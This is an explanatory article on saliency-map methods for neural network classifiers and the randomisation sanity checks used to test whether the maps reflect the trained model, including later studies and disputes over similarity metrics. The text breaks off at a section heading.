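# Sanity checks for saliency maps and what the maps tell people

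## What saliency maps are and what counts as new information

A saliency map is a picture that shows which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's prediction. Each part of the input, which is usually an image, gets a score, shown as colour or brightness. The terms "attribution map", "sensitivity map" and "heatmap" mean much the same thing. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a model, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

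These uses assume that the map reflects the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed simple experiments to test this, and some widely used methods failed them. A map that passes can still be of little use, because the viewer normally already has the image and the prediction. It is harder to determine what the map adds to these than whether it reflects the network.

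### From scores to a map

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, either one per pixel for brightness or three per pixel for red, green and blue, and returns one score for each class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes, so it returns 1,000 scores for each photograph. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, but saliency methods mostly start from the raw score. As Simonyan and colleagues note, a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

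An output such as "tiger cat" doesn't show which pixels led to it. A saliency method takes the network and the image and computes a score for each pixel or region. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, illustrate this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Their map for the class "tiger cat" highlights the cat and not the dog, and their map for "boxer" does the reverse. The maps differ only because they were computed for different class scores on the same photograph.

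Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of pixel scores fit the same prediction, because an image has one unknown score for each input value and only one prediction to divide among them. Every method therefore adds an assumption about what "mattered" means, and the formulas below differ mainly in that assumption.

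### The methods

Write x for the image as a list of numbers, S(x) for the score of one chosen class, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. The *gradient* ∇S(x) is a list as long as x:

∇S(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each entry is the rate at which the class score changes as one pixel value changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all the entries. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three channels, which leaves one non-negative number per pixel.

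*Gradient times input* multiplies each pixel's rate of change by the pixel's own value, as an estimate of how much that pixel contributes to the score:

x ⊙ ∇S(x)

Both methods rely on the slope at a single point, which can be zero even when the input matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the most common building block of these networks; it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the input no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

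Their remedy is *integrated gradients*. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′, often a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

(x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇S(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average slope is one half. The input differs from its baseline by 2, so its score is one half times 2, or 1, which equals the whole change in output. The scores always add up to this change, S(x) − S(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

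A drawback of integrated gradients is that its attributions depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns one half to each input. From a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns nothing to the first input and everything to the second. Neither result is a mistake, because they divide up the effects of two different changes in the inputs.

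*SmoothGrad* averages the gradient maps of n copies of the image, each with fresh random noise g added:

(1/n) · [∇S(x + g₁) + … + ∇S(x + gₙ)]

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced this averaging in *SmoothGrad* because raw gradient maps look speckled. They suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that people can't tell apart. The averaging also works on top of other methods. Some later descriptions, including Sarpong and Commey's, average absolute values instead. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but the absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

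*Guided backpropagation* changes the backward pass itself. When an ordinary gradient travels back through a ReLU, it continues only where the unit was active, that is, where its value a was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition, that the backward signal r must be positive too:

r(below) = r(above) if a > 0 and r(above) > 0, otherwise 0

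The result shows sharp detail, but it is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves point out.

*Grad-CAM* stops short of the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations recording where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the last convolutional layer, gives each a weight αₖ equal to the average gradient of the class score over that map, and adds them up:

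ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

The outcome marks the regions whose high-level features raise the class score. It is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the last layer of two standard networks, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph. *Guided Grad-CAM* restores fine detail through multiplication:

(stretched Grad-CAM map) ⊙ (guided backpropagation map)

Selvaraju and colleagues combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM because guided backpropagation alone gives nearly identical maps for the two classes in the photograph of the cat and the dog. The difference between the combined maps therefore comes mainly from the Grad-CAM factor.

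*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score at the output and pass it back layer by layer, so that the total stays the same at each step. In their basic rule, unit k hands unit i in the layer below a share of its relevance R in proportion to what i had supplied to k on the way up, namely its activation aᵢ times the connecting weight wᵢₖ:

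R(i←k) = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

LRP is a family of rules. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, this rule gives the same map as gradient times input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the αβ-rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, it keeps only the positive ones. Guided backpropagation and most forms of LRP are called *modified backpropagation methods* because they send a custom score backwards instead of the gradient.

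It matters a good deal for the tests whether these formulas give scores with a meaningful sign and whether they multiply by the input.

| Method | Sign | Multiplies by the input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes, though many displays drop it | No |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes, by the difference from the baseline |
| SmoothGrad | Yes in the original formula | Only if the smoothed method does |
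| Guided backpropagation | None that marks evidence against the class | No |
| Grad-CAM | No, the final ReLU removes negative scores | No, it multiplies by the last layer's activations |
| Guided Grad-CAM | None that marks evidence against the class | No, except for the same activations |
| LRP | Yes under the ε-rule; no with α = 1, β = 0 | Yes |

Guided backpropagation can still produce negative values at the pixels, because the weights of the first layer may be negative. But it discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass, and Wang and colleagues consider its inability to show negative influence a clear drawback.

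The sign of a gradient can be hard to interpret even when it is meaningful. Smilkov and colleagues compare a white ball on a dark background, where brighter pixels raise the score for "ball", with a dark ball on a bright background, where brighter pixels lower the score. The ball is equally important in both photographs, but the gradients have opposite signs. This is one plausible reason why absolute values gave them clearer pictures on ordinary photographs, while the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which were always white on black.

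Multiplying the gradient by the input can turn a sharp border between black and white in the photograph into a border in the map, even if the gradient has none there. If black has the value 0, it also gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the map leaves out a black ball on a white background even when the classifier correctly finds it.

### A model simple enough to check by hand

The case for multiplying anyway is clearest in a linear model, f(x) = w·x, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gradient is w. It is the same for every image, and SmoothGrad gives w as well, since averaging a constant changes nothing. Gradient times input gives x ⊙ w. For integrated gradients the slope is w all along the path, so

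(x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ w dt = (x − x′) ⊙ w

Adebayo and colleagues print w/2 here instead of w. This is a mistake caused by an extra factor inside the integral. Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), but with w/2 they would add up to only half of that.

Ancona and colleagues give a numerical example of such a model. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which ranks the second investment much higher. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives contributions of 105,000 and 10,000, which rank the first higher and add up to the final 115,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second contribution, but its own total requires 10,000.) An investor would use the gradient to decide where to put another dollar and the contributions to see where the existing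 money came from. A sensitivity map and a contribution map can therefore rank the same inputs in opposite orders and both be correct.

Replacing the weights w with random numbers turns the gradient map into pure noise. With a black baseline, integrated gradients becomes the photograph multiplied by noise, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a noisy version of the input image. Every non-black pixel of that map depends on the model's weights, but the outline of the object, which is what a viewer recognises, comes from the photograph.

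### Three questions to put to a map

*Does the map depend on the model?* If a map stays the same when the model's weights change completely, it cannot help anyone find a fault in those weights. This rules it out for any use that concerns the model. Finding that a map does depend on the model establishes much less, because, as the linear example shows, the map's numbers can change while it still shows mainly the photograph.

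*Does the map depend on what the model learned?* Adebayo and colleagues point out that a network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and filters, shapes how it represents an image even before training. A map might reflect only that. In their medical example, someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and trains a network on them. If the resulting maps match those from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the original maps explained nothing about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis. A map might also reflect features that stand out to any observer, such as sharp outlines, which an edge detector can find without a trained model.

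A saliency map gives a person new information if it helps them answer a question that they could not answer from the image and the prediction alone. Whether it does depends on the viewer as well as the map. If a network labels a photograph "wolf" and the map highlights the wolf, the viewer learns little, because they could already see where the wolf is. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that highlighted the snow would let the viewer predict that the model will fail on a husky in snow, which neither the photograph nor the label reveals. The question may also be about the image rather than the model, such as which disease an X-ray shows.

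Whether a map depends on the model and its training is only loosely related to whether it is useful to people. A map that doesn't depend on the model at all can still help someone examine the image by highlighting a faint outline. A gradient map may depend on every learned weight and still look like scattered dots from which nobody can extract anything. Experiments on networks can determine whether a map depends on the model and on its training, but its usefulness has to be tested on people.

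### Why a plausible map settles none of them

Most people judge a saliency map by looking at it, which shows only whether the map matches their own idea of where the evidence is. If the network labels an image "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the method seems to work. Adebayo and colleagues observe that an edge detector's output can match the viewer's idea too, and they warn of confirmation bias in viewers who take the highlighted edges for an explanation of the prediction.

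Agreement with people's expectations is also a poor standard because an accurate map can look wrong, for example when the model relies on snow. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical requirements such as completeness because they could find no empirical test that distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the method. Ancona and colleagues add that people favour maps close to their own expectations over those from methods that may reflect the network's behaviour more closely.

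They also give a small example with a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients neatly highlighted the empty middle of the digit, which makes sense because a zero has no strokes there. A cruder method, which blanks one pixel at a time and records the change in score, did not. They then removed pixels in the order that each map ranked them. The cruder method's choices changed the score more for roughly the first 20 pixels, and integrated gradients' choices changed it more after that. Nobody could have told from the maps alone that integrated gradients was the better guide to groups of pixels but the worse guide to the few that mattered most individually.

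Much of the early literature nonetheless judged maps partly by whether they looked plausible. Smilkov and colleagues chose SmoothGrad's noise level by eye and favoured maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth and that the speckle in raw gradients might accurately reflect what the network does. Selvaraju and colleagues held that a good explanation should locate the object, and they measured how well a box drawn from the map did so. Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5 per cent on the top prediction, compared with 61.1 per cent for gradient maps. This measurement is useful to someone who wants software to find objects without hand-drawn boxes for training, but an object's location is not new information to a viewer who can already see it.

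A saliency map depends on both the image and the model, and a viewer cannot tell from a single map how much each contributed. Adebayo and colleagues therefore hold the image fixed, randomise the network's weights or the labels it trains on, and compare the maps from before and after.

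## Running the two randomisation tests

Statisticians use randomisation tests to compare a real experiment with an artificial one in which the factor of interest is random. Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to saliency methods by randomising either the learned weights or the training labels.

### Randomising the weights

The weight randomisation test needs only a trained network and some test images. Its main form is cascading randomisation:

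1. Compute the map of each test image with the trained weights and store it.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and leave every other layer as it is.
3. Compute the maps of the same images again, for the same class, and measure how similar each one is to its stored counterpart.
4. Replace the weights of the next layer as well, without restoring the previous one, and measure again. Continue down to the input, until no learned weight remains.
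5. Average the similarity over the images and plot it against the number of randomised layers.

The class should stay the same in step 3 because a network with random weights will usually predict a different one, and using that prediction would change the class as well as the weights. If the curve falls, the map depends on the weights. If it stays flat near 1, the method produces much the same map whatever the network has learned.

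In a variant called independent randomisation, the tester randomises one layer, measures how similar the new map is to the original, and restores the learned weights before moving to the next layer. This shows which layers the map depends on, whereas the cascade shows how the map changes as more and more layers are randomised. Starting the cascade at the output is a choice that affects what the early stages can reveal.

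The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 93.9 per cent of test photographs. Inception v3 consists of blocks that each contain filters of several sizes, so Adebayo and colleagues randomised it block by block, in 17 stages. At each stage they replaced the filter weights and biases, as well as the batch-normalisation variables, which rescale the activations inside the network. Replacing only the weights would have left some of what the network had learned in a block that was supposed to be random.

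"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" repeated the test on two small networks, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers. Both were trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes. On the digits, the networks reached test accuracies of 99.2 and 98.7 per cent respectively. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

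### Shuffling the labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing at all. A map can therefore pass the weight test by reflecting general visual patterns that any training would have produced, whether or not they have to do with the correct labels. The label randomisation test compares two networks that have both been through training:

1. Copy the training set and shuffle its labels, so that each image keeps its pixels but receives a label at random.
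2. Train a network of the same architecture on the copy until it reproduces more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels.
3. Check that its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.
4. Compute maps of the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels, and compare them.

Without the threshold in step 2, training might stop much earlier, and the maps might then differ only because one network was better trained than the other. Shuffled labels have no pattern, so a network can reproduce 95 per cent of them only by memorising individual images, which deep networks do easily.

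Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, which consist of small grey images with plain backgrounds. Their evidence that a method ignores the labels therefore doesn't show how the test would turn out on photographs. The test also requires a second full training run, which is probably why later researchers have mostly used the weight test.

### Scoring the similarity

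Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 and compared maps by eye and with four scores:

- the rank correlation of the signed values, which registers whether a pixel has switched from counting for the class to counting against it;
- the rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores such switches;
- SSIM, which compares the maps patch by patch as pictures;
- the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels.

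They used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because both scores suit natural images better than digits and clothes.

To find out what a low score means, they compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. For gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all four scores were within 0.005 of zero. The highest score between two pictures of noise was 0.078, for HOG. Unrelated maps therefore score about zero, but this comparison doesn't show how far a score has to fall before a map counts as changed. Judging that would require another reference point, such as the similarity between the maps of two properly trained networks.

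### What passed and what failed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change at any stage of the cascade, on any network or dataset, and barely changed when a single layer was random.

In a medical example, Inception v4, a later version of the network, was trained to estimate children's ages in months from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for this network and for a copy with completely random weights. A radiologist could not tell from the copy's map that it cannot estimate age.

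Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. It failed even though Grad-CAM passed, so evidently one factor that depends on the model is not enough to make the product visibly depend on the model. Guided backpropagation ignores the upper layers because of its rule for the backward pass, which later work analysed mathematically.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks had lost their learned weights. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected this similarity, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Randomisation scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it, but left the outline in place because both methods multiply by the input.

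The verdicts depend partly on which score is used. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients follow the same curve, so by that score the three methods are equally sensitive to the weights. The gradient's clear pass and the others' mixed results must therefore rest on the other scores and on how the maps look. Grad-CAM passed, but by SSIM its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and these three methods had the highest SSIM in the plot.

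In the label test, gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but for a handwritten zero they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the network had learned only random labels. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in their signs, and the digit remained easy to recognise. This effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, so multiplying by the input removes it from the map. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could conceivably accept such a map as legitimate.

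An earlier, shorter paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reached a harsher verdict. They ran the cascade on 200 test images per dataset, scored it with rank correlation alone, and concluded that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks. Gradient and integrated gradients maps changed at first, then stayed remarkably consistent as the middle blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. In the longer paper, Adebayo and colleagues responded to criticism of this version and reported the correlation both with and without signs, though the treatment of signs was itself later disputed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change in either paper, so their failure is the firmest result.

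### What a result permits one to conclude

Adebayo and colleagues explain the logic of the tests in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a saliency method's map the same. If the intended use requires the map to respond to such a change, the method is unsuitable for that use.

Guided backpropagation is therefore unsuitable for debugging a network's weights, even if its maps look plausible, but it may still help someone who only wants to bring out the contours in an X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a check to run before using a method for a particular purpose, and say explicitly that they are not passing judgment on existing methods.

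Passing the tests supports no comparable conclusion. It shows only that the map changed after everything the network had learned was destroyed, which is a very weak requirement. A procedure could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and colour the pixels with the resulting numbers. Any change to the weights would produce a completely new picture, so the procedure would pass both tests with correlations near zero, but its pictures would explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

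Scores between the extremes are harder to interpret because even an untrained network's random filters respond differently at an edge than in a uniform area. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple classifier, using only the features of an untrained convolutional network, misread just 2 per cent of MNIST digits. In the longer paper, they add that an untrained network fitted only to one damaged image can remove noise from it or fill in its gaps.

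They call this the architecture's role as a prior, meaning what the network contributes before it has seen any data. A map that changes little after randomisation may still carry information about the architecture, and they accept its use where knowledge of the architecture is enough. It is hard to think of a case where that knowledge would be enough to explain why a network made one particular prediction. Because of the prior, though, some similarity between the two maps is expected, so a score moderately above zero is weak evidence of failure.

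### The test in current use

Researchers who publish a new saliency method or apply an old one in a new field now often include the weight test. A study of crop disease shows how much the result can depend on the stage at which it is read. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognise 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves. It classified more than 99 per cent of test images correctly. They then ran the cascade on 40 photographs of apple leaves and recorded the average rank correlation with the original maps.

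| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (the last layer) | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Last feature block as well | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Blocks 14 to 17 as well | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Blocks 10 to 13 as well | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Blocks 6 to 9 as well | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Grad-CAM's sharp drop at the first step follows from its formula. MobileNetV2 averages each of its last feature maps over the image and passes the averages to a single linear layer. Grad-CAM therefore weights each feature map in proportion to the linear layer's weight for that map and class. Randomising the linear layer replaces all of Grad-CAM's weights. The remaining correlation of 0.39 comes from the feature maps, which are still the trained ones.

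SmoothGrad's correlation stayed between 0.75 and 0.81 until the randomisation reached the middle of the network. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad "partly fails" and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. The second conclusion goes further than the numbers support. If image structure alone produced the map, the correlation would have stayed high to the end, but it fell to 0.256, not far above Grad-CAM's 0.177. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that these SmoothGrad maps depend on features learned in the middle of the network and very little on the top layers, which turn those features into a diagnosis. That is still a serious limitation for a farmer who wants to know why the network chose apple scab over black rot. The maps were also unsigned, so the correlation could not detect pixels that switched from evidence for a disease to evidence against it.

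The check changed how Saini and Manikandan read another of their results. They had estimated the diseased areas of each leaf from its colour and recorded how often a map's highest-scoring pixel fell inside them. SmoothGrad's did so in 61.6 per cent of the images and Grad-CAM's in 32.0 per cent, against about 15.6 per cent by chance. SmoothGrad's higher rate does not by itself show that it is the better guide to the disease, because diseased spots differ sharply from the rest of the leaf in colour and texture. A method that mainly responds to contrast would find them whether or not the network relied on them.

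There is no agreed score below which a map passes. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) applies the cascade to a network that steers a car. The rank correlation fell to 0.44 partway through and ended at 0.56 with all the weights random, and the paper concludes that the map depends substantially on the trained weights. Saini and Manikandan judged SmoothGrad more harshly on the apple leaves, even though its score ended far lower, because they gave weight to the early stages. For a second driving network, the rank correlation was undefined because the randomised maps became almost uniform, leaving no order of pixels to compare.

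Maps that resemble the output of an edge detector can still depend on the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that can produce such maps. To find out whether the maps came from the image alone, the researchers randomised all of a network's weights at once and compared the maps of 100 ImageNet photographs before and after. The Pearson correlation between the old and new maps was 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by an average of 4 per cent of their combined area. Guided backpropagation also draws outlines, but unlike those of SEAMS, they did not move when the weights changed.

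### Passing in practice

Some researchers conclude more from a passed test than it supports. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed a classifier called the Hindered Transformer. A transformer cuts the image into patches and normally mixes information between them. The Hindered Transformer limits this mixing so that each class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches, which the saliency map displays. In the cascade, the correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 once the last layer was randomised and then levelled off. They take this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees.

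But the drop was close to inevitable. Jeanneret and colleagues compute the map by applying the last layer to each patch's contribution, so randomising that layer necessarily changes the map. The better reason to trust the map is that its values add up to the class score by construction.

An experiment on video classifiers shows that passing the test can mean little. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested four saliency methods on VideoMamba, a network that reads the patches of a video one after another. The experiment compared the maps for 300 short clips of people handling objects before and after all the network's weights were randomised at once. It also included two fixed pictures as controls, one highlighting the centre of the frame and one of random noise. The controls scored 1.00 because neither depends on the network. All four real methods scored between 0.01 and 0.06,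 a clear pass by the standards of the 2018 experiments.

One of the four was Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. It scored 0.06, but its maps for the predicted class and the runner-up had a correlation of 0.71. Similar actions may rest on similar evidence, so Trędowicz and colleagues also compared the predicted class with a class picked at random. Across three datasets and three network sizes, Layer-CAM's correlations stayed between 0.70 and 0.77, while those of their own method, READ, stayed within 0.06 of zero. Layer-CAM's maps depend on the weights but look much the same whichever action they are meant to explain, so a viewer can learn little from them about why the network chose one action over another.

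Integrated gradients had the best sanity score but was not the best at finding the evidence the network used. Its maps had the lowest correlation after randomisation, 0.01, and also the lowest between the predicted class and the runner-up. Trędowicz and colleagues then measured how quickly the class probability rose as they restored the highest-ranked patches to a blanked clip, and how quickly it fell as they removed the same patches from the full clip. On a score combining the two, where higher is better, integrated gradients reached 0.205 and MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this kind of network, reached 0.451. The weight test did not reveal this gap, because both methods passed it easily, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.05.

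### Failing in practice

The test still catches methods that ignore a large part of the network, including new ones. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, and compared the maps by signed rank correlation. Integrated gradients fell to 0.10 and gradient times input to 0.08, in line with the 2018 results. Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, stayed at 0.999. SplitLRP, one of the methods they propose, stayed at 0.999 to 1.000, and they acknowledge that it is insensitive to those layers.

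A map can fail in this way even when the calculation behind it changes. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass of several methods as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels, so the paths can be compared as well as the finished maps. After complete randomisation, the paths in a vision transformer differed from the originals about as much as the paths of unrelated networks differ from each other. The maps from one layer-wise relevance propagation rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps, because adding up the paths at each pixel hid much of the change. The paper still counts this as a failure of the map, which is the right conclusion for a viewer, who never sees the paths.

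Whether a method fails can also depend on which similarity score is used. Zimmermann and Loho measured the SSIM of the same maps and obtained 0.48 for deconvolution and 0.58 for integrated gradients. Deconvolution was therefore the more sensitive of the two by SSIM, even though rank correlation had rated it insensitive to the randomised layers and integrated gradients strongly sensitive to them.

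## Measuring whether two maps differ

The result of the weight test can depend on how the tester prepares the maps and which measure they use to compare them. In the dispute over integrated gradients, for example, the earlier and shorter of the two 2018 randomisation papers had concluded that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had invented integrated gradients with a third colleague, replied in *A Note About* that the apparent similarity came from dropping the signs of the pixel scores and from counting pixels that score zero in every network. They tested only this method, on MNIST, and did not claim to have shown that it is trustworthy.

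### Signs and shared zeros

Rank correlation replaces each pixel's score with its rank among all the pixels in its map, giving tied pixels their average rank. It then correlates the ranks from the two maps. If the ranks are based on absolute values, a pixel that switches from strong evidence for a class to strong evidence against it keeps its high rank.

Black pixels make this worse. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero, whatever the model's weights. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. When the maps are compared by absolute value, these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and their matching ranks outweigh differences among the digit's pixels.

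An example with ten pixels, eight of them black, shows the size of the effect.

| Pixel | Score, trained | Score, random | Position by absolute value, trained | Position by absolute value, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 3 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | −1 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The average position is 5.5. Multiplying each pixel's deviations from this average in the two maps and adding the products gives 8 × 1 + 2 × (4.5 × 3.5) = 39.5. The squared deviations within either map add up to 8 × 1 + 4.5² + 3.5² = 40.5. The rank correlation is therefore 39.5/40.5, or 0.975, which looks like a nearly perfect match. But the two lit pixels swap places, so the correlation over those two alone is −1. If the signs are kept, the correlation over all ten pixels is also −1, because the zeros then lie between the negative score and the positive one, so they share the average position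 and contribute nothing.

The same arithmetic works for a whole image. If a fraction z of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the absolute values of the rest have a rank correlation of r, the correlation over all pixels is approximately

(3z + r(1 − z)²) / (3z + (1 − z)²)

When half the pixels are shared zeros and the rest are unrelated, the formula gives 0.86. Sundararajan and Taly found a value above 0.8 when they simulated this case with random positive numbers. When 80% of the pixels are shared zeros, the result lies between 0.967 and 1, whatever the rank correlation among the remaining pixels. The rank correlation of absolute values on a typical digit could therefore barely fall below 1, however much changing the weights altered the map.

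Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST images, using a convolutional network with three hidden layers, and compared the maps in three ways.

| Comparison | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Close to 1 |
| Absolute values, lit pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The correlation of 0.4 on the lit pixels comes from the image that both maps share, not from what the network learned. Each map is the image multiplied by a set of gradients, so a pixel ten times brighter than its neighbour will usually have the larger absolute score in both maps, even if the gradients are random. To measure this effect, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by unrelated random vectors and compared the products. The average rank correlation on the lit pixels was 0.424, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of 0.413 to 0.437.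 The correlation between the maps of the trained and randomised networks fell to roughly this value as soon as the output layer was randomised, so the maps were about as dissimilar as the formula normally allows.

Few pixels in colour photographs are exactly black, so shared zeros cannot explain the results there, but multiplication by the image can. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied an image by two random vectors and found that the image's structure dominates the product, especially when much of the image is empty.

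### What the display hides

The same choices affect what a viewer sees. Sundararajan and Taly redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. As the network's weights were randomised, the scores for parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative. The trained network's map highlighted entire strokes, while the randomised networks' maps looked disjointed. When the maps show absolute values instead, the same 8 is visible throughout.

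Even the signed display hides the sum of the scores, which equals the change in class score from the baseline to the image. This sum approached zero as the weights became random, because the network no longer favoured the original class. But the display stretches every map to the full range of brightness, so a map whose scores add up to almost zero looks as vivid as the original. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their own scaling can stop the scores from adding up to the change in class score, but contend that this would not affect how people perceive the maps.

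Sundararajan and Taly concede that "humans consume the visualizations and not the numbers", and that researchers still need to find out how viewers interpret the difference between the two maps. Their correction establishes that the numbers produced by integrated gradients depend on the weights, but it doesn't help a radiologist whose software shows absolute values, because the software removes the signs, which are what changed. The two sides' measurements are both useful. The signed correlation shows whether the scores depend on the network, and the unsigned one is closer to what a viewer of an unsigned map could notice.

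### Removing the input from the map

A direct way to find out how much of a map comes from the image is to compute the map without multiplying by the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) did this for integrated gradients in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. Their "local" version keeps only the averaged gradient, without the factor (x − x′) used in the usual version, which they call "global".

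They ran the cascade on an Inception network with ten random draws of the weights at each stage. From the third randomised layer onwards, the local maps looked like noise, while the global maps still showed the object. The SSIM of the local maps was almost half that of the global ones. These results come mainly from one photograph, though the averages over ten photographs were similar. In a label test on MNIST, the digit also stayed visible in the global maps and disappeared from the local ones.

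The signed rank correlation fell to near zero for both versions once the last layer was random. This score therefore does not reflect the effect of the input factor, which determines whether a person can still recognise the object.

Text gave a different result. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients scores every number, and the researchers added up the scores for each word. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity between old and new maps was near zero for both versions. The lists have no visible outline for the multiplication to carry over, and positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum. Integrated gradients' failure on photographs therefore depends on the kind of input and on how the scores are combined for display.

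Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplier. This diagnoses the problem but doesn't fix it, because a map without the multiplier shows sensitivity rather than contributions. A developer who needs contributions still has to use the global map, which includes the multiplier, but can check how much of its visible structure comes from the image.

### Why noise scores well

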